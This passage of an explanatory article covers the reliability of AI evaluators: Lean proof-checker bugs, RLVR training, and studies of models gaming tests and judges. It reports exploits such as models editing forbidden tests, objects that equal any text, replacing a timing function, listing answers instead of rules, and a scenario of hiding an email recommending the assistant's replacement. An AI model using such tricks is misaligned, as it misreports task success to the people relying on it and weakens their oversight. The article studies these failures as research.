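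Automatic provers are useful for finding these errors because they may take the easiest route to a proof, even if that leaves the intended problem unsolved. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and mostly find faulty statements when they inspect the results. Baez mentions that Aristotle also found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 through an error in its formal statement.

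A prover will probably expose a mistake that makes a statement easy to prove or disprove, but a flawed statement that is about as hard as the intended one may look like any other unsolved problem. The maintainers also require human review and encourage contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition, for example that a definition of polynomials with odd coefficients applies to *x* + 1.

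Even so, an audit of the 100 statements used to compare the provers found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could produce false acceptances. Half of the sample were solved research problems and the rest were simpler statements, so the error rate for open conjectures could be quite different.

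### Added axioms and bugs in Lean

A Lean file can also add axioms. If it adds the desired theorem as an axiom, a one-line proof will pass the kernel. *Formal Conjectures* therefore accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This rules out *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and native_decide, a command that runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result without having the kernel check it. In a social media reply to regehr (2026), a programmer reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had used native_decide when asked to prove a standard theorem. The theorem was not in doubt, but the programmer had to trust the software that runs Lean programs as well as the kernel.

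The kernel itself has had bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. Lean's lead developer, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of a complicated kind of definition. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, one of the independent kernels. Nanoda did check that part, but the proof exploited an unrelated bug in it as well. Lean's developers released a fix for Lean's bug within an hour of the report, and nanoda's had already been fixed.

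Kumar was demonstrating a weakness, so this wasn't a case of a model gaming its reward. His demonstration does show that a second kernel can fail along with the first if someone targets both. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug worked even with Comparator, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted copy of the statement. An earlier July bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, was less serious. Lean's developers explain that it worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, where such programs already had simpler ways to cheat.

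False proofs can also get through without a kernel bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The security company had found a flaw in the function Lean uses to split strings of text.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool experts within a year. The proof has to pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours after experienced Lean users begin to discuss it. Max expects this because AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts will catch them because Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, when someone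 writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

The Collatz case supports Thomas's view so far, since reviewers easily found the trick. But they had good reason to be suspicious of a sudden answer to a famous problem. A false proof of a minor lemma in a million lines of generated code would attract less attention.

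### What people still have to read

Formal checking greatly reduces how much people have to read. The release described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists its twelve main formal statements and the axioms they depend on. A reader who wants to check the translation has to read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages of mathematics.

But the statements are only as reliable as the definitions they use, and a short theorem can depend on many of them. Max and Thomas recommend treating definitions as suspiciously as mathematicians treat new axioms. A definition that a model recently wrote for its own theorem deserves a much closer look than Lean's standard definitions, many of which mathematicians have used and tested for years.

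Readers also have to compare the formal theorem with what its authors say about it. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist. That stronger result needs its own formal proof or a traditional check by mathematicians.

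## Language models rewarded for right answers and passing tests

Many problems have a known answer, and most programming exercises have tests, though few problems come with a formal statement that Lean can check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these known answers and tests to train language models. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A program compares the answer with the known one, or runs the tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a right answer earns 1 whether the argument before it was sound or muddled.

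A common method of learning from these rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and answer *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The score applies to the whole text, including any wrong turns in the reasoning. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

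### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They trained it with an accuracy reward and an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between set markers. They placed no conditions on what the reasoning said.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, and overtook the average human competitor. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on but became common after about step 8,000. Longer responses can contain more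 of these words, and the researchers doubled the length limit at step 8,200, so the counts may exaggerate the change in how the model reasoned.

Developers usually train a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". They point out that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them, so a model that imitates the solutions gets little practice at either.

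Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, DeepSeek's model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek researchers say this training let it produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

One drawback of this freedom was that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which neither reward discouraged. For DeepSeek-R1, the more polished version, the researchers added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. When they tested this reward on a smaller model, its mathematics stayed about the same but its coding got slightly worse, so mixing languages may have helped a little.

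Guo and colleagues also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning tasks, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training, and because retraining the judge takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek-R1 still needed learned judges for qualities such as helpfulness, which no simple rule can measure. In one run with the helpfulness judge, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. The final training stage used the learned judges only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

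A language model can be an unreliable judge of whether an assistant completed a task. In *Gaia2*, a test of assistants on a simulated smartphone, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared two evaluators on 450 attempts that people had labeled. When a language model judged by itself, only 53% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. The figure was 99% for an evaluator that compared the assistant's actions with a reference solution and used a language model only for parts such as the wording of a message.

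### New strategies, or old ones more often

AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences in Go that no human had played. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also leads language models to new strategies. It may only make them more likely to use strategies they already had.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

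1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A, per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B, per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more useful to someone who asks once, yet it can no longer solve problem B at all.

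Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version did.

The original models might have reached correct answers by guessing, since a mathematics checker tests only the final answer. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school-level word problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

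The researchers also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the original model. They were about as predictable as the solutions the original model tended to write itself, though this check covered only two problems. From all these results, the researchers concluded that the training had introduced no fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts.

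The number of attempts to allow is partly arbitrary. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Similarly, a program that only imitated professionals would eventually have played Move 37 by chance, whereas AlphaGo chose it because its search rated the move highly.

The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a reply from researchers who trained models for longer and argue that, with unfamiliar tasks and enough training time, reinforcement learning does find and reinforce new solutions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, add that a fall in pass@256 can hide such gains. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training. If that reflects its true success rate, it will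 almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on the problem can't improve pass@256, but it concentrates the model's answers on fewer approaches, which can make other problems unsolvable.

In their main experiment, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. Their checker gave −1 for a wrong answer, so the model could presumably still learn from these problems to avoid what had failed.

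However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model couldn't solve the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the problems that seemed newly solvable may have been solvable all along.

Other results from 2026 point both ways:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did add a modest improvement in reasoning.
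- *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that in competitive programming, a model trained by reinforcement learning kept a substantial lead over its starting version even at 256 attempts. The starting version had already learned from worked examples.
- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that a model with a billion parameters improved from 58.0% to 61.3% at one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% at 256. They conclude that the knowledge was already there. That fits the high starting figure, but the rise at 256 attempts is the opposite of what Yue's team found.

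*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers first taught models to reason forwards, backwards or in both ways, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models that knew only one direction improved on problems suited to it but stalled at about 60% or 50% accuracy overall. The model that knew both learned to use each where it worked, but reinforcement learning didn't teach the other models the direction they lacked.

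The two views differ less than they seem to, because making known steps more reliable can let a model find new solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that the chance of completing a long argument is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Given 256 attempts, the model would almost certainly miss the solution before training and almost certainly find it afterwards, although it has learned no new kind of step.

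On this evidence, short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes models use their existing strategies more often, and harder tasks and longer training can add new ones. Most of the experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about a system like the one that proved the local smoothing conjecture. That proof was new, but we can't tell from it how much of the system's ability came from reinforcement learning.

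### Gaming after reasoning training

If training mostly makes successful behavior more frequent, it can also make exploits more frequent if the model already produces them occasionally. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in all eight of their settings. In each pair, developers had made one model from the other mainly through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

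| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from angry customers more often than from satisfied ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer when the file that describes the task is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends replacing the assistant |
| Sales | Logging invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Coding (easy and hard versions) | Passing all the tests, including one that is wrong |
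| Multiple choice, with the scoring revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader will reportedly favor |
| Multiple choice between actions | Choosing a bad action because it earns a high reward |

The trained model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. An increase in that range would raise a rate of 10% to between about 13% and 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo models whose starting version had already learned from the written reasoning of other trained models. The next smallest, 56%, was from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1.

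Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The developers had trained the models on many coding problems, so the models may have learned similar exploits during training. But gaming also rose in settings such as customer service, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to the kinds of tasks used in training.

Some of the increase is probably because the trained models were more capable. The untrained models had trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that can't do a task at all can't game it. The developers had also trained some of the models in other ways, including with learned judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

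More reasoning at test time had a weaker effect. Every model gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. However, the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. In one, which they tested in the coding and data entry settings, they told the model what to do if it couldn't complete the task. In coding, this greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but the other models gamed about as often as before or slightly more. In data entry, it worked well for all the models, with gaming rates below 3% except for Grok 4, at 7%.

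The other change was an explicit ban on the exploit, such as fitting the code to the test cases. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in coding. Designers also have to know about an exploit in advance to ban it, and they often don't.

### Tests that contradict the task

Deciding whether a model has gamed a task usually takes judgment. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. In one version, a single test expected a wrong result, for example that 7 is not a prime number. In the other, two tests expected different results from the same input. The prompt told the model to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was flawed, so any pass had to be an exploit.

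On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one wrong test and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong test, it passed only 2.9%. Stronger models generally had higher pass rates, although newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Many exploits edited the tests, even though the prompt forbade this, but others were more inventive. GPT-5 satisfied two tests that expected different error codes by creating a type of object that counted as equal to any text. AlphaEvolve had redefined the length of a list in much the same way. Some programs counted how often a test had called them and changed their answer the second time.

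The wording of the prompt made a large difference on puzzles with conflicting tests, where GPT-5's rate was 92% under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest. For software projects, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the instructions and pass all the tests, so a model that passed them was doing part of what the user had asked. The rates under the strict prompt are therefore better evidence of gaming.

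Zhong and colleagues tried several other measures:

- Hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero, but models then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.
- Making the tests read-only prevented edits without this loss, but other exploits still worked.
- Letting the model stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
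- Limiting the model to one submission reduced the average gaming rate from 38% to 33%, but also lowered success on the original tasks from 83% to 80%.

These rates don't measure how often models game ordinary tasks, which usually have an honest solution. METR, which evaluates AI models, found gaming on tasks that did have honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues cite its June 2025 report on models such as o3, which cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on AI research tasks. In one case, a model replaced the function that measures time, so the scoring program recorded a false speed.

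Rates still differ widely among much newer models, as CheatBench found with the forbidden game engine.

### Lists instead of rules

A model can also game a reasoning task without altering any tests. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that separated them. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". A checker that only compares the predicted directions with the real ones accepts both the rule and the list. Other answers looked like rules but named particular cars, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0 or car 10".

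The researchers told these apart by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same answer again, because a list of names fails after the renaming while a rule about red cars still works.

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 took the shortcut in four, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort took it in more than 80, and GPT-5 nano took it in 368. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule in 3% and used a shortcut in 74%. A checker that tested only directions would have scored it at about 77% on those tasks.

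None of the models without RLVR took the shortcut. Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models with this training, but two OLMo 3 models that had the training never took it. OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took it 13 times. RLVR seems to produce the shortcut only sometimes. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI had trained its models.

Their training experiment is better evidence of the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One earned its reward from the simple checker and the other from the check with renamed trains. In the run with the simple checker, the reward from that checker and the score for real rules rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the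 two measures stayed together throughout.

### When false acceptances do little harm

Faulty tests don't always teach a model to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short Python exercises. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and others for passing a separate set of about a hundred. The original tests accepted many programs that failed the larger set. An audit confirmed that about 48% of these programs were wrong; the remaining disagreements reflected problems with the test sets.

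After 400 steps, the copies trained with the weak tests scored 0.2 percentage points lower on new exercises than the others, and the data made a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. The rate of false acceptances was about the same at the end of training as at the start, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong answers. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making, and that the model had not learned to exploit the tests.

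The results may differ because the checkers allowed different kinds of error. Listing the trains works on every train task, so each success reinforces a strategy that will work on the next one. In Zhang's largest group of false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a bug that happens to pass the tests for one exercise is unlikely to help with another. Zhang's experiment was small and short, so it can't rule out learned exploits in larger models.

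### Looking for discovery and gaming in one run

None of these studies measures discovery and gaming in the same training run. Helff's team comes closest, because it tracked real success alongside the reward. But finding a valid rule about red cars isn't necessarily a discovery, and the team didn't check whether the model found rules it could not have found before training. Chen's team looked for newly solvable problems but checked only final answers, so its count could include lucky guesses.

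Researchers could combine the two designs. Before training, they would give the model several hundred attempts at each training task and note which ones it never solved. They would then train it with the simple checker and use the renaming test to sort its later successes on those tasks into real rules and lists. This would show whether the two appear together, and whether learning lists keeps the model from finding rules it would otherwise have found. The experiment would still miss new ways of solving tasks that the model could already solve, because pass@k counts only solved problems.

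## When checking is easier than finding

Rewards for right answers and passing tests are practical because checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one. A difficult sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the idea into a prediction. According to Wei, an AI researcher, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

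- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them.

For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than finding one, and for others it is harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. A designer can make checking easier in advance, for example by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests.

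Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular. AlphaEvolve's records are better evidence, and Wei calls AlphaEvolve perhaps the greatest public example.

Another of Wei's examples shows what the prediction can miss. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly check that it works. But this check only shows that the photos load, not whether the site stores passwords safely, so it would pass many bad websites. Wei's fourth property covers this problem, but the other four can all hold for an evaluator that accepts exploits.

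### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap by what an evaluator achieves and left out what it costs. A model *f* answers a question many times, a verifier *g* scores the answers, and the researchers keep those with high scores. If *J* is the average true quality of a set of answers, then

gap(f, g) = J(answers kept) − J(all answers).

If 40% of all a model's answers are right, but 70% of the ones it keeps are, the gap is 0.3. A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.01, so the researchers also divide the gap by the fraction of all its answers that are wrong. In the first example, that gives 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

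Song and colleagues mostly had language models check their own answers to mathematics problems. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of checking, so filtering their answers did not help, even though some were correct. With certain methods, the relative gap grew steadily with training computation.

A model can also be too lenient when checking answers about things it knows. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained language models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on a different cure, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct.

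### Genuine successes and false acceptances

Whether a search with a cheap evaluator yields discoveries or exploits depends on how often it produces each. Suppose that each attempt is a genuine solution with probability *g* and an accepted exploit with probability *e*, and that the evaluator accepts every genuine solution. It then accepts an attempt with probability g + e, so the genuine share of accepted solutions is

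g / (g + e).

| | g | e | Expected in 10,000 attempts | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.2 | 0.002 | 2,000 genuine, 20 exploits | 99% |
| Hard problem, same exploit rate | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 1 genuine, 20 exploits | about 5% |
| Hard problem, stricter evaluator | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 genuine, 1 exploit | 50% |

Checking may take the same effort in all three cases. But an evaluator that looks excellent on the easy problem is nearly useless on the hard one. Even when its false acceptances become twenty times rarer, half of the solutions it accepts on the hard problem are still wrong. For 99% of them to be correct, *e* would have to fall to about one in a million.

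More attempts don't help. In the second row, the search makes about 476 attempts on average before the evaluator accepts one, and 95% of the time the accepted attempt is an exploit. A faster evaluator shortens the search but doesn't change that percentage.

Easy checking is therefore not enough. False acceptances also have to be rarer than genuine successes, which are very rare on hard problems. These are also the problems where people most want a discovery. If an evaluator has no false acceptances, everything it accepts is genuine, however small *g* is. This is why a proof checker is so valuable when the formal statement is right.

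Song's gap can be calculated from the same two numbers, g and e. If quality is measured only as right or wrong, the gap is g/(g + e) − g, which is 0.79 in the first row of the table and less than 0.05 in the second.

### Resampling until the tests pass

When checking a program takes little effort, a simple approach is to have a model write programs until one passes the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined how much this can improve a weak model's results. They used two sets of short programming tasks that come with a few tests each, then checked the programs that passed against much larger sets of hidden tests.

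Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Many of these models, even with unlimited attempts, would not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

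The share of acceptances that were false also rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks. In an invented set of 100 tasks, half are easy (g = 0.5, e = 0.005) and the other half match the second row of the table. After one attempt at each task, about 1% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the model keeps trying until every task has an accepted program, 48% are wrong.

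Stroebl and colleagues then weigh the harm from wrong programs against the good from right ones. If a wrong program does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting a program does more good than harm on average only when the share of accepted programs that are correct is above c/(1 + c). For c = 4, that threshold is 80%, and the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation was free. For larger values of c, the best number could be zero.

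The experiment used older models, and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. For some model families, false acceptances rose only slowly with more attempts. Most of the wrong programs contained ordinary bugs rather than ingenious exploits, but the arithmetic is the same for both because the evaluator can't distinguish bugs from exploits.

### Learned judges under pressure

For qualities such as helpfulness, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when answers are optimized to score well on such a model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used these to pick answers or to train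 a model to write them, and then scored the results with the large one.

The true score, as given by the large model, first rose and then fell. When the researchers generated *n* answers and kept the one the small model liked best, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd).

*d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), after which more selection makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

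A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did. It gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its true score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. So a more capable model doesn't always make its evaluator less reliable.

More human judgments help, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that *M* comparisons between answers can support. If *K* is the KL divergence that the designer allows, the improvement grows roughly as

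√min(log M, K).

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, the data can't guide further optimization, which risks fitting the reward model's errors. Ignoring constants, doubling the achievable improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The formula fitted their experiments well. These used up to 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of humans.

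In a small experiment, Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, had a computer guess short programs that turn given numbers into other numbers, then compared a sound way of selecting among the guesses with a learned one. Selecting by running the programs, the sound method, raised the average score from 0.08 with one guess to 0.83 with 2,048. Selecting with a learned model that rated programs by how they looked helped up to about 512 guesses, and then the score fell back to 0.10. In a larger version of the task, the learned model's results leveled off instead of collapsing.

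### When training favors the exploit

Repeated sampling leaves *g* and *e* as they were. Training changes both. Moya and colleagues worked out when this makes the exploit share, q = e/(g + e), grow. Let *s* with a subscript stand for the change in the model's parameters that most increases the (log) probability of one group of answers: correct (G), exploits (H) or rejected (N). The exploit share grows when

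(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case learning to answer correctly makes exploits less likely relative to correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with *q*, so exploits can lead to more exploits.

In the simplest case, a model chooses among three answers, one of each kind, and has a separate adjustable preference for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the exploit share grows only if it is already above one half. Training would raise the 99% in the table's first row but lower the 5% in the second row even further.

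A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so the threshold can be different. It also has many possible exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a model would pick up first. They multiplied how often the model produced each exploit before training by how often the evaluator accepted it, and called the product the exploit's *exposure*. This is in effect the part of *e* that comes from that exploit.

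The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language model as the only judge. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The untrained model rarely wrote such answers, so they first mixed 14 of these patterns into its training examples.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that exploit in six runs, and the model's habits alone in two. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether an exploit would take hold. On hard problems, an exploit took hold in all three runs with a judge whose accuracy was 0.979, but in one of three with a related judge whose accuracy was 0.933.

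No exploit took hold on easy problems. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on hard and easy problems, but before training the model got about 17% of its attempts right on the hard ones and 76% on the easy ones. We would expect this difference in exploits from the ratio of *g* to *e*. Lyu and colleagues attribute it more specifically to their use of GRPO, which gives a rewarded answer more weight when most other answers to the question fail. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on the hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

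One exploit, a lone brace, took hold even though it initially earned a reward in less than 1% of responses, far less often than the model was right. The ratio would not have predicted this. The exploit probably took hold because a lone brace, like the list of trains, can work on every problem, while each problem has its own correct answer.

These results come from one small model with planted exploits. Exposure also predicted only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to another exploit that the judge accepted more often.

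### Why the gap can close

Better generators can narrow the gap. When Song and colleagues used the same verifier on answers from stronger models, filtering helped less. When a model repeatedly trained on answers it had approved, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and its answers became less varied.

A closing gap can be good or bad news. Song's measure is close to zero when a model is right 99% of the time, because filtering has almost nothing left to remove. It is also close to zero when a model is right 40% of the time but its wrong answers have become as convincing as its right ones, because filtering no longer improves accuracy.

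In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that producing a sophisticated candidate program is no longer difficult and that reliably checking it has become the harder problem. People often can't say in full what they want until they see a program that lacks it. As a model improves, it also gets better at satisfying the evaluator in ways nobody intended. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective, so developers have to keep improving the evaluator along with the model.

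Their training runs give real values for the two rates. A coding model earned rewards when its repairs to real software passed tests. On average across three benchmarks, 40.2% of its attempts passed cleanly, and 28.6% passed after suspicious behavior such as looking up the published repair. About 58% of the passing solutions were therefore clean. In a run that penalized such behavior, 60.5% of attempts passed cleanly and 0.6% passed after suspicious behavior, so 99% of the passing solutions were clean.

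The same monitor imposed the penalties and counted the exploits, so any exploit it missed would count as clean. But the run without penalties does show the pattern the team describes, in which the pass rate could stay high late in training while the clean pass rate fell sharply.

The team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. A low *g* can therefore indicate a bad evaluator, and a developer who picks unsolved tasks because they look hard will collect many faulty ones.

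The gap closes completely if the generator also writes the tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models repeatedly rewrite both a program that plays Atari games and the tests for it. GPT-5.5's program for Pong passed all of its own tests and lost 21–0, slightly worse than random play. Its program for Breakout also had a perfect score on its own tests but averaged 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. The tests were very easy to run, but passing them was weak evidence that a program played well. This can happen without cheating, since a model that misunderstands the game can build the same mistake into both the program and the tests.

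### Hard problems with strict checks

Unsolved mathematics is a good test of what strict checking can do when *g* is tiny. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems whose solutions a program can check. Ten have known solutions, and the rest were unsolved when the researchers collected them. Some require constructing an object, such as three 10-by-10 Latin squares that fit together in a certain way, and a program can check every required property exactly.

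Most of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that people can only approximate. The evaluator compares the formula's value with the known digits, usually to 20 places. The model sees at most five digits, so a wrong formula has practically no chance of passing by luck. But a program can also pass by computing the number directly, for example by numerical integration, without finding any formula. So a language model reads each solution and rejects any that use forbidden methods like this one.

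| Model | Solved | Right number, forbidden method | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 16 | 45% |
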